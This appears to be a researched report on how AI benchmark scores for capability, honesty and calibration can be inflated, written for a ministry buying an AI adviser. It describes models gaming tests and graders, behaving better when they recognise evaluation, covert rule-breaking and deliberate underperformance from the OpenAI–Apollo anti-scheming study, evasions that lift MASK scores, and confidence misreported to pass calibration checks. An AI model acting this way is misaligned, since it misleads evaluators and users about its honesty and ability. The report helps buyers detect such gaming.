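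These results are reassuring about ordinary competition between researchers if a buyer only wants to rank models, but they are less useful for setting a fixed pass mark. By the formula above, a model that scored 80% on the old ImageNet would score about 69% on the new one, so it would fail a pass mark carried over from the old test even if its developer had done nothing wrong. This history also includes nobody who trained on the test pictures to win a contract. And because ImageNet has 50,000 test pictures, chance moves an 80% score by only about 0.2 points, far less than on an honesty benchmark with about 1,000 questions.

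### A rebuilt arithmetic test

Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI repeated the Recht team's image-recognition experiment with language models, adding more checks on difficulty. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. The writers matched the number of steps in each problem, and the team discarded candidates until the sizes of the answers matched too. The writers did not use language models.

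The researchers then checked whether the new problems were harder. They showed people four old problems and a new one and asked them to pick the odd one out. People chose correctly 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new test was no harder and perhaps slightly easier. The researchers also tested two language models whose training data is older than GSM8k, so neither could have learned from it. Each model scored about the same on both tests.

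With those checks in place, the questions are unlikely to explain a fall in a newer model's score. Some models' scores fell by up to 8%, and almost every version in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. Scores also fell substantially for several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The scores of the leading models of 2024, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, fell little or not at all. Zhang and colleagues think that strong models may have learned to do the arithmetic whether or not they had seen the test. They point out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score held up, and a company would be unlikely to remove test questions from the training data of just one of its models.

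A model could score lower on the new problems and still have real ability. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size. But tuning can mislead a buyer by making a small model look better than an equally priced rival that is slightly stronger.

The study covers 2024 models and problems that strong systems already found easy. A model can learn a general method for solving arithmetic problems but not for answering questions about obscure facts, so there's less reason to expect a stronger model that saw the answers to such questions to do as well on new ones.

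### When the questions are faulty

The most detailed recent evidence comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model has to fix each bug, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes two separate problems with the benchmark.

One problem was faulty tasks. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and they judged 59.4% of them defective. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. About 82 tasks were defective, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, compared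 with the best published score at the time of 80.9%.

The other problem was contamination. The bugs, their fixes and the discussion around them are public, and developers train on public code. OpenAI first noticed this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks the company considered nearly impossible without inside knowledge. In one case, the model's written reasoning drew on release notes that described the missing detail. If exposure explained all 31, it would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score, and perhaps more if it also helped on tasks the model could have solved anyway. OpenAI does not publish such an estimate, and some of the 31 might have been good guesses.

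The two faults also interact. When the hidden tests check for something the task doesn't mention, a capable model fails but a model that has seen the answer passes, so the defective tasks partly measure prior exposure to the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found contamination to be less common and less severe.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with a final human check judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. Some hidden tests were too strict, and others were so lax that they passed incomplete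 fixes. The engineers judged lax tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

Faulty questions can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. A model at 80.3% fails about 144 of the 731 tasks, so even if every failure were on a broken task, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the automated review found. Lax tests were the main fault in only about 30 of those 200, so the model must also have passed at least about 26 tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code, or it may have seen the answers, and we can't tell which from the pass rate alone.

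OpenAI had its own reasons to look closely, since it helped create SWE-bench Verified and competes on both that benchmark and SWE-bench Pro. But it also gave up scores on which its models did well. The timing is more worrying for a buyer, because an agency that had followed OpenAI's advice in February and written SWE-bench Pro into a contract would have learned about five months later that nearly a third of the test was defective.

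### Detecting contamination from outside

A buyer usually has the delivered model, or only a connection to it, but not the training data, which the most direct methods require. These include text matching, searches for questions with similar meaning, and the method Yang and colleagues propose, in which a language model compares each test question with its closest matches in the training set. The vendor could run such a search, but the buyer would have to trust the result.

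A tester without access to the training data can give the model the first half of a test question and see whether it supplies the rest word for word. Yang and colleagues do not treat the result as proof either way. A model may complete a common phrase it never saw in a test, and a model trained on paraphrases won't reproduce the original wording.

A tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to text can check whether the test questions are unusually predictable to it. Zhang and colleagues tried this on GSM8k. Models to which the old problems were more predictable tended to have scores that fell further on the new ones, but the rank correlation was only 0.36 (1 would be a perfect match). The old problems were rather unpredictable to one of the models with the largest falls. That model had learned from automated feedback on its reasoning, which Zhang and colleagues suspect carried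 information about the solutions. The old problems were highly predictable to the Llemma models, whose developers had found a few of them in the training data, yet those models' scores hardly fell. Developers might also have collected training problems similar to the test, or chosen which version to release by its benchmark score, and this method can't detect either practice.

OpenAI tested more aggressively for prior exposure to SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, correct fix and hidden tests. GPT-5 then questioned another model for up to 15 turns, adapting its questions to draw out details that model should not have known. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people reviewed the strongest cases. All three models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so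 for one task when given only the task's ID number.

If a model can recite a particular fix from a number, that is strong evidence that it saw the answers in training, since general programming skill would not let it do this. Failing to extract anything proves much less, because the model may have learned from the answers without being able to recite them, or the vendor could have trained it to refuse such requests.

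Testing a model on new questions measures how much its score is inflated, not just one cause of the inflation. This works best alongside a comparison model that cannot have seen the old test. Suppose the ministry's adviser scores 86% on the public benchmark and 79% on 1,000 new questions, while a comparison model scores 70% and 67%. The comparison model's fall suggests that the new questions are about 3 points harder, so tuning would account for about 4 points of the adviser's 7-point fall.

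The 4-point estimate is rough. A weaker model may fall further than a strong one on harder questions, as Recht and colleagues found with image classifiers, so the comparison model should be about as good as the adviser. With 1,000 questions in each test and unrelated errors, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so chance alone could easily produce it. The ministry would need about 1,800 questions in each test for a 4-point estimate to be twice its standard error, or fewer if the two models tended to miss the same questions.

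## How can an honesty score rise without a more honest model?

New questions show whether an adviser has memorized the answers to old ones. They are less useful for detecting habits that earn points on any question of the same kind, such as preferring answers that begin with "No" or never admitting ignorance. The ministry's contract requires 85% on a public honesty benchmark. The ministry could have meant TruthfulQA, SimpleQA or MASK, and a vendor can easily raise the score on any of them without making the adviser more honest.

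### TruthfulQA and the look of a true answer

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to check whether models repeat common misconceptions. In the original form, a model answers in its own words, and a person or a second model judges the answer. Many developers use a multiple-choice form instead, because a computer can grade it instantly. The model picks the one correct answer from a list with four or five incorrect ones.

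The lists were flawed because many of the options were paraphrases of one another. The creators had originally written them as reference answers to help graders recognize free-text answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA*, published by Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja in January 2025, used two rules for choosing an answer without using the question. The first discards any answer that would make another answer on the list true as well, since only one can be correct. For example, if the options for the meaning of "Puff the Magic Dragon" include both smoking weed and smoking marijuana, neither can be right. The second picks the odd one out.

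On the 256 questions that Turner labeled by hand, random guessing scores about 22%. He calculated that the two rules together could reach 79.6%, though he says this may be a slight overestimate because of a logical flaw that Alex Cloud pointed out. A language model that applied the rules without seeing the questions scored 66.6%, compared with 60% for GPT-4 at its release, when it could see the questions.

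TruthfulQA's creators replied with *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* (2025), a version with only two options per question. They matched each incorrect answer to the correct one in format and length where they could. They also argued that earlier results were probably valid, because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the longer lists, whereas capable models that exploited the extra options should have done better on the old version. But guessing earns 50% on the new version and about 22% on the old one, which weakens this argument. The close match between models' results on the two versions is better evidence that the shortcuts had not changed the models' ranking.

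The two-option version also has shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the correct answer from the options alone. It was right on 83% of questions it had not trained on. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used a simple statistical classifier based on six features of an answer's wording: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long they are and how varied they are. Without the questions, the classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. Their project page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones.

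The pattern arises innocently, because the questions are about misconceptions and the truthful answer is often "No". But it can still lift an adviser over the ministry's pass mark. An adviser that knows the answers to 60% of the two-option questions and guesses the rest would score 80% on average. If for the rest it instead chose whichever answer looked truer, and was right 69% of the time, it would score 60 + 0.4 × 69, or about 88%.

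An adviser that favors longer answers with negations and hedges would do badly when the false answer has those features. Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs of this kind, in which the true answer was a bare statement. Their six-feature classifier got every pair wrong. They also used TruthfulQA to train classifiers on the internal representations of small language models. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% on the reversed pairs, well below chance, but 63.4% on ordinary factual questions. If a regulation permits night convoys, a model with the same habit could wrongly tell a staff officer that it doesn't.

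They also removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern. On the remaining 476 of 790 pairs, their classifier scored 52.2%, close to chance, and 14 open models kept a similar ranking (a correlation of 0.915, where 1 would be the same order). After training on the cleaned set, the Llama-based classifier improved to 45.0% on the reversed pairs, still worse than chance. Namjoo and colleagues do not claim that the cleaned version is free of shortcuts, and its questions are still public, so contamination remains possible. It's unclear how much ordinary chat models use these cues. Chandak and colleagues note that a model that sees both the question and the options need not exploit a shortcut that exists. The risk that it will is greater when a vendor trains on the pairs.

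Chandak and colleagues would drop the options, let the model answer freely, and have a second model compare the answer with a reference. This is close to the original form of TruthfulQA, which rates how informative each answer is as well as how truthful. It rates both because a model that replied "I have no comment" to every question would state no falsehoods. A contract that named only the truthfulness rating would therefore reward a model for not answering.

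### SimpleQA and the reward for guessing

The usual mistake with SimpleQA is to write a contract that counts only correct answers. This treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, although SimpleQA's grader separates the two. If a model has a probability c of guessing right, guessing earns c points on average and declining earns 0. Guessing therefore raises the expected score even for a question about someone's birthday, where c is about 1 in 365. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that declining is never the best response under this kind of scoring.

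Suppose the ministry tests an adviser on 1,000 questions. The adviser is confident on 400 of them and gets 95% of those right. On the other 600, its best guess is right 20% of the time. The vendor can deliver the adviser with an instruction either to admit ignorance on those 600 or to always give a best guess.

| How the contract scores the test | Adviser that admits ignorance | Adviser that always guesses |
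|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 38% | 50% |
| Correct answers, as a share of attempted questions | 95% | 50% |
| F-score (the harmonic mean of the two rows above) | 54% | 50% |
| Correct minus incorrect, as a share of all questions | 36% | 0% |
| Correct minus three times incorrect, as a share of all questions | 32% | −100% |

The model has the same factual knowledge in both columns. One sentence in its instructions raises the score in the first row by 12 points and the number of false answers from 20 to 500.

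OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. A buyer that counted only correct answers would have chosen o4-mini, which gave nearly three times as many false ones. OpenAI had a commercial reason to publicize a comparison that favors its newer model, but that doesn't change the arithmetic.

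Other scoring rules can also be gamed. If the contract scores only attempted questions, the vendor can raise the score by making the adviser decline all but the easiest. The F-score penalizes this, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it still encourages some guessing. With C correct answers and A attempts on N questions, the F-score equals 2C / (N + A), so one more attempt raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. The honest adviser in the table would raise its expected score by guessing whenever it is more than 27% sure.

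Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty L for each wrong answer. A model with confidence c then has an expected score of c − (1 − c)L for answering, which is above zero only if c is greater than L / (1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. The buyer has to choose L, and the right choice depends on how much harm a false answer does, which is greater for a bridge limit than for a form number.

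Kalai and colleagues propose writing the penalty into each question. A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), tested how the scoring affects a developer's choices. The researchers added a simple safeguard to four models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which had each model answer a SimpleQA question twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard reduced errors but also reduced the number of correct answers, so a vendor rewarded for correct answers would leave it out. When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, the versions with the safeguard scored better at every penalty they tried. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher.

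Even if the test states the penalty, a vendor could game it by training the adviser to be careful whenever a question mentions a penalty. Staff officers will not usually mention one. The ministry could avoid part of this problem by putting the same penalty in the delivered product's standing instructions and testing the product with those instructions in place.

Benchmarks have been slow to change. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know." *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a newer test in the style of SimpleQA. The test reports how often models decline to answer and how accurate they are when they do answer, but its main score is still the share of correct responses. The paper acknowledges that guessing is the best strategy for that score.

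Access to reference material also raises a SimpleQA score. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so a vendor that lets its adviser search the web during the test should score much higher. This helps the ministry only if the delivered product can search too, and a system on a closed military network may not be able to. OpenAI says some models now score near 100% on SimpleQA. At that level a buyer learns little about whether a model admits ignorance, because the model rarely meets a question it can't answer.

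### MASK and the evasive answer

MASK is closer to the definition of honesty because it compares what a model says under pressure with what the model believes. To find the belief, Ren and colleagues ask a neutral question in several ways. They also give the model a prompt with a reason to lie, such as a role in which the true answer would be unwelcome. A judge model then classifies the resulting statement as consistent with the belief, contrary to it or evasive. MASK scores the accuracy of the belief separately.

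Ren and colleagues found that the larger models they tested were more accurate but not more honest, and that models with high scores on truthfulness tests often lied under pressure. These results date from early 2025, so developers have had time to train on the public examples.

The simplest way to raise a MASK score is to turn lies into evasions. Suppose the ministry's adviser answers 35% of the pressure prompts honestly, evades 25% and lies on 40%. Its honesty score is 60%, because evasions do not count as lies. The vendor then trains it to decline requests that sound like press statements or sales pitches, which turns 30 of the 40 percentage points of lies into evasions. The score rises to 90%, well above the pass mark, but the adviser still answers only 35% of the prompts honestly.

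Part of that gain may be real, because an adviser that refuses to write a misleading briefing is safer than one that writes it. How much is real depends on whether the refusals extend beyond the style of the test. MASK applies pressure mostly through short written prompts that assign a role or a goal. In service, the pressure might instead come from an officer who mentions during a long conversation that the colonel has already approved the route, or from the same hint in an email the adviser is summarizing. The 500 private examples that Ren and colleagues held back will catch a vendor that memorized the public ones, but they are less likely to catch one that trained on the style, since both sets share it.

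A vendor can also tune its model to the judge that grades the answers. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers by hand and disagreed with the automatic grader on only two, but those answers were short and nobody had trained a model to exploit the grader. A vendor that knows which judge the ministry will use can run it privately on thousands of statements and train the adviser to favor phrasings that pass. For example, an adviser might say, "Engineering documents have supported loads of up to 60 tons on this bridge," when it treats the current limit as 40. The statement is literally true of an old manual, so a judge might call it evasive rather than a lie, even though a convoy commander who read it would probably drive across.

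A model could also score higher on MASK by answering neutral questions inconsistently. MASK counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief, and it identifies a belief only when the model answers neutral questions consistently. An inconsistent model would therefore have fewer beliefs to contradict. It would also be less useful, and a buyer could notice by checking how often the test found a belief.

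### Honesty scores that follow general capability

A vendor can sometimes raise an honesty score just by using a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. It compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the correlation among chat models was 0.81, so differences in capability account for about two-thirds of the variation in scores (0.81² ≈ 0.66).

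In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that the largest models were generally the least truthful on TruthfulQA. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* accepts that the best scores now tend to come from the most capable models, but argues that a high score requires both knowledge and what it calls a truthful orientation. If every laboratory had trained its models to be equally truthful in orientation, most of the remaining differences in score would come from knowledge, but the training would still have mattered. As evidence, the paper reports that models without the later training that turns them into chat assistants score much lower than chat models of similar general ability.

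An 8-point gain on TruthfulQA might mean that the vendor has trained its adviser to resist popular falsehoods, or that it has moved to a larger model. A more knowledgeable adviser is useful to staff officers, but it may still not report what it knows when a user wants to hear something else. MASK seems less vulnerable to this confusion, because Ren and colleagues found no improvement in honesty with scale. A buyer could ask each vendor for its adviser's scores on ordinary knowledge tests and check whether the adviser's honesty score is higher than those of other models with similar knowledge.

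### Tests that a model can recognize

Honesty is a propensity, or a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a model that can be honest may be honest only under certain conditions. An arithmetic test, by contrast, measures a skill, and a model that cannot multiply large numbers gains nothing by realizing that it is being tested. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue in *Machine Psychometrics*, without measurements of their own, that such tendencies become visible only when testers systematically vary the conditions, and that models can learn the wording of humility without the disposition.

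Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Let r be the share of test prompts that a model recognizes, h its honesty rate on those and u its rate on the others. Its test score is then:

r × h + (1 − r) × u

Suppose the ministry's AI adviser recognizes 60% of the test prompts, and is honest on 95% of those and 70% of the rest. Its score is 57 + 28 = 85%, which just passes. If nothing in staff officers' requests resembles a test, its honesty rate in service is 70%. New questions in the same format would not fix this, because the adviser would recognize them too.

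Models seem to learn to recognize tests without anyone teaching them to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured how often the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model referred to being evaluated. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This training was meant to improve the model's capabilities and was not safety training. So a vendor could unintentionally produce an adviser that behaves better in tests.

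The 20.6% would miss any recognition that the model did not mention in its written reasoning. A model may also mention a test without changing its behavior, but the researchers found evidence that awareness does affect behavior. Misconduct rose when they made the model less aware of being tested and fell when they made it more aware. System cards for later models also describe recognition of test scenarios, and some report efforts to measure recognition that never appears in the written reasoning.

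### Does honesty training carry over?

A vendor that trains its adviser to do well on honesty tests may also make it more honest elsewhere. Apollo Research and OpenAI found some of the best evidence for this. They trained models to read and reason about a written set of principles before acting. The principles prohibited covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%.

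That is a large drop on tasks the model had not trained on. The researchers still found misbehavior when they searched harder for it, and they could not rule out that part of the drop came from the model recognizing the tests. If that recognition explained most of the drop, the ministry would see a much smaller improvement in actual use.

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), by Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, describes training a model to follow its main answer with a separate confession about whether it obeyed its instructions. The training rewards the confession only for being honest, so admitting that the main answer was wrong or that the model took a forbidden shortcut doesn't lower its reward. On tests unlike the training tasks, the model often confessed to faults that its main answer had hidden, and training improved this modestly.

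Confessions do not make the main answer honest, so an officer who reads only the main answer could still be misled. Confessions could help the ministry if it requires the delivered adviser to show them and checks a sample against the facts.

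## How can a model pass a calibration test without knowing when it is right?

The ministry's contract also requires an ECE of at most 0.05 on 1,000 questions. This condition sets no minimum accuracy, and an adviser can meet it by stating the same confidence with every answer.

### Two advisers and one limit

With N answers in total and n in a given confidence group, the formula for ECE is:

ECE = sum over all groups of (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

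Testers often use ten groups, each covering 10 percentage points. The Brier score needs no groups. If q is the stated confidence in an answer and y is the outcome (1 or 0), the formula is:

Brier score = average over all answers of (q − y)²

Suppose the ministry tests two advisers, and each answers 700 of the 1,000 questions correctly. Model A states 70% confidence in every answer. Model B states 99% confidence in half of its answers and gets 95% of those right. It states 57% confidence in the other half and gets 45% of those right.

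Model A's answers all fall into one group, whose accuracy equals its confidence, so its ECE is 0. Model B is overconfident in both of its groups:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.95 − 0.99| + 0.5 × |0.45 − 0.57| = 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08

The ministry must therefore accept Model A and reject Model B. Luck is unlikely to change this, because if these rates hold in the long run, Model A would fail fewer than one test in a thousand and Model B would pass fewer than one in a hundred.

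Yet staff officers would often do better with Model B. Suppose an officer gains 1 unit by relying on a right answer, loses 3 by relying on a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses by looking the answer up in the manual. The officer should then rely on an answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Model A's confidence never gets that high, so the officer looks everything up and gains nothing. With Model B, the officer relies on the 500 answers given at 99% confidence, of which 475 are right and 25 wrong, and gains 475 − 75 = 400 units.

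Model B's overconfidence does matter when a wrong answer loses much more than a right answer gains. If a wrong answer about a bridge loses 30 units and a right one gains 1, the officer should rely only on answers that are more than about 97% likely to be right. Model B's stated confidence of 99% is above that threshold, but its actual accuracy of 95% is below it. On the same 500 answers, the officer would lose 750 units from the 25 wrong answers and gain 475 from the right ones, for a net loss of 275, and would have been better off with Model A.

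### The three parts of a Brier score

The Brier score reflects both Model B's overconfidence and its ability to tell good answers from bad ones. When all the answers in a group carry the same stated confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + difficulty

- Calibration is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy. Lower is better.
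- Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and higher is better.
- Difficulty is a × (1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. It is largest when the model gets half the questions right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0 | 0.008 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0625 |
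| Difficulty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.156 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.08 |

Model B has the better Brier score because its higher resolution outweighs its poorer calibration. Foster and Hart (2023) give a starker example, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster predicts a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, and another predicts 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25.

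Calibration still has value for someone who acts on the numbers. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that a person who repeatedly makes the best decision for each stated probability has no regret in the long run if the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the person could not have done better by reading "70%" as some other number. This guarantee also applies to Model A, because regret does not count the benefit of information that the adviser never gave.

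Foster and Hart also construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters whose ranking depends on the scoring rule. One does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under another reasonable rule. A buyer choosing between two calibrated advisers should therefore consider which mistakes would harm its staff most.

Replacing the ECE limit with a Brier limit of 0.18 would make the ministry accept Model B and reject Model A. But vendors could get around this limit too, because the Brier score depends partly on how difficult the questions are. An adviser that gets 80% of the questions right and always states 80% confidence has a Brier score of 0.16, so it would pass without separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

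### Groups, temperature and the mix of questions

The choice of confidence groups can hide errors in a model's confidence. Suppose a model assigns 72% confidence to 500 answers and gets 80% of them right, and assigns 78% to another 500 and gets 70% right. The answers it rates higher are wrong more often. With groups 10 points wide, all 1,000 answers fall between 70% and 80%, where confidence and accuracy both average 75%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. With groups 5 points wide, it is 0.08.

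Narrower groups cause a different problem, because chance produces gaps between confidence and accuracy in small groups even if the adviser is perfectly calibrated. Suppose such an adviser is right 70% of the time and spreads its confidence evenly between 40% and 100%. On 1,000 questions, the usual 10-point groups hold about 167 answers each, and the expected ECE is about 0.026. Groups of one percentage point hold about 17 answers each, and the expected ECE rises to about 0.08, so the perfectly calibrated adviser would normally fail the ministry's test.

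Model A's expected ECE is about 0.012 however narrow the groups are, because all its answers are in one group. A vendor could therefore improve the perfectly calibrated adviser's ECE by making it state 70% every time. Officers could then no longer use its confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be right, and its Brier score would worsen from 0.18 to 0.21.

Recalibration is more useful. A language model gives each possible output a raw score, called a logit, and software converts the logits into probabilities. In temperature scaling, one form of recalibration, a developer first divides all the logits by a positive number T, the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The most likely answer stays the most likely, so accuracy does not change. The developer chooses T using data held out from training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017)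 compared several recalibration methods and found that temperature scaling, the simplest and fastest, was often also the most effective.

A vendor can adjust stated confidence in a similar way by treating it as odds. At T = 1.56, Model B's odds of 99 to 1 become 19 to 1, or 95%. Its 57% becomes 54.5%, which is still too high, because no temperature can move a confidence from above 50% to below it. The ECE falls from 0.08 to about 0.048, so Model B now passes. Its Brier score improves only from 0.156 to 0.152, because its answers and resolution are unchanged. But an officer who sees 95% instead of 99% would look up the bridge limit and avoid the 275-unit loss.

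How much this helps officers depends on the data used to choose the correction. Developers usually pick the temperature that makes the held-out answers most probable. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes a variant that picks a temperature for each type of output by minimizing the ECE. A vendor could do the same with questions that closely resemble the ministry's, which would make the adviser's confidence accurate for those questions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed.

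The mix of test questions can change an adviser's score even if the adviser doesn't change. Suppose an adviser always states 90% confidence, and is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. If a share h of the test questions is hard, its ECE is 0.4 × h, so it meets a limit of 0.05 as long as no more than one question in eight is hard. But if half of the questions officers ask are hard, its stated confidence is 20 points higher than its accuracy.

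Calibration errors on different topics can also cancel out. An adviser that always states 75% confidence might be right on 65% of questions about regulations and 85% of questions about logistics. On a test with equal numbers of each, its ECE is 0. For an officer who asks only about regulations, the adviser is 10 points overconfident. Vendors can influence the mix of questions by suggesting samples, or by the SimpleQA tactic of declining the hard ones.

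### Passing with no knowledge at all

Model A at least needs an accurate estimate of its own overall accuracy. But statisticians and economists have proved that in some settings a forecaster can pass calibration tests with no relevant knowledge. In the basic setting, a forecaster states the chance of rain each day and sees whether it rains before making the next forecast.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who can randomize can match stated probabilities to observed frequencies as closely as desired, whatever the weather. For any forecaster who cannot randomize, some sequence of weather will leave the forecasts poorly calibrated.

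A simpler strategy is enough to pass a weaker test, which only checks whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe it:

- If the forecasts so far have been too low on average, say 100%.
- If they have been too high, say 0%.
- If they have matched the frequency exactly, say 50%.

If a weather forecaster's past forecasts were too low on average, a forecast of 100% either reduces the total shortfall or leaves it unchanged, because it can't be too low. If they were too high, a forecast of 0% does the same to the excess. The average signed error shrinks toward zero even if the forecaster knows nothing about the weather.

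*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) explains the proof for full calibration as a game between the forecaster and Nature, who picks the weather to make the forecasts miscalibrated. If Nature had to announce the odds it would use, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to one of a fixed list of values, and be nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, players who can randomize in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss do just as well without seeing the other's strategy first. So there must be a single randomized forecasting strategy that works against every possible sequence of weather.

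In response, a tester might require calibration on separate subsets of days, such as even-numbered days or days after rain. Foster and Vohra describe a later proof that a forecaster can pass even an endless list of such checks. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) generalizes the result to any test that does not reject a forecaster who states the true probabilities. For any such test, some forecasting strategy passes on every sequence of outcomes.

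Olszewski and Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that rarely rejects the true probabilities and uses only the forecasts and outcomes observed so far. Some tests instead require the forecaster to state in advance what it would forecast after every possible history. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct one of these that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing.

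An acceptance test differs from the setting of these theorems in three ways. The adviser normally answers all 1,000 questions before anyone grades them, so it can't use later answers to offset earlier errors. It also chooses its own answers and can be wrong on purpose, while a forecaster can't affect the weather. Finally, the theorems assume nothing about how the weather behaves, but the ministry can draw its questions from a stable pool. If it does, the vendor doesn't need a randomized strategy. It can measure the adviser's accuracy on similar questions and have the adviser state that number as its confidence in every answer. If the estimate is within 5 points of the accuracy on the test, the adviser passes.

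The theorems concern tests that pass or fail a single forecaster, so a buyer may still be able to tell an informed forecaster from an ignorant one by comparing the two. In Foster and Hart's rain example, a buyer could see which forecaster knew more by comparing their Brier scores.

Foster and Vohra add that keeping the test secret does not help the tester in their setting, because a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from known ones. This doesn't undermine private test sets, which hide the questions. In Foster and Vohra's setting, the tester hides the rule for judging forecasts, and the forecaster still sees each outcome before making the next forecast.

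### When a misleading forecast scores better

The theory fits continuing checks better than a single acceptance test. Suppose the ministry grades some of the adviser's answers each month and ties payment to the ECE over the whole period. In the first month, the adviser states 80% on 200 answers and gets 140 right. The vendor sees the grades. The next month, the adviser gives 200 answers that are each 90% likely to be right, and 180 are right. If it honestly states 90%, the ECE over all 400 answers is 0.05. If the vendor makes it state 80%, then 320 of the 400 answers stated at 80% are right and the ECE is 0, even though the stated confidence misled officers in both months, first by being too high and then by being too low.

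*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probability of the next event gets the best expected score, at least approximately, by stating it. In its simplest example, events come in blocks of three, where the first is a coin flip, the second never happens and the third always happens. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over many blocks, the coin will rarely come up heads exactly half the time, so the honest forecaster will usually have a small calibration error.

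A strategic forecaster can avoid it by saying 50% for the coin and then 50% again for an event whose outcome is already certain. If the coin came up heads, the forecaster says 50% for the second event, which won't happen. If it came up tails, the forecaster says 50% for the third, which will. Every block then adds one event that happened and one that didn't to the 50% group, so the calibration is perfect.

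The gain here is small, because the honest forecaster's ECE over 1,000 forecasts would be only about 0.007. But Haghtalab and colleagues show that in some settings a strategic forecaster has an ECE of zero, while the honest one's stays well above zero however many forecasts the tester collects. ECE was one of the two worst measures they reviewed. An honest forecaster can get a large ECE by stating a slightly different probability each time, which leaves a single outcome in each group. The perfectly calibrated adviser had the same problem when the tester used one group per percentage point. It could improve its score by stating a false 70%, so ECE can reward misreporting even when the vendor gets no feedback.

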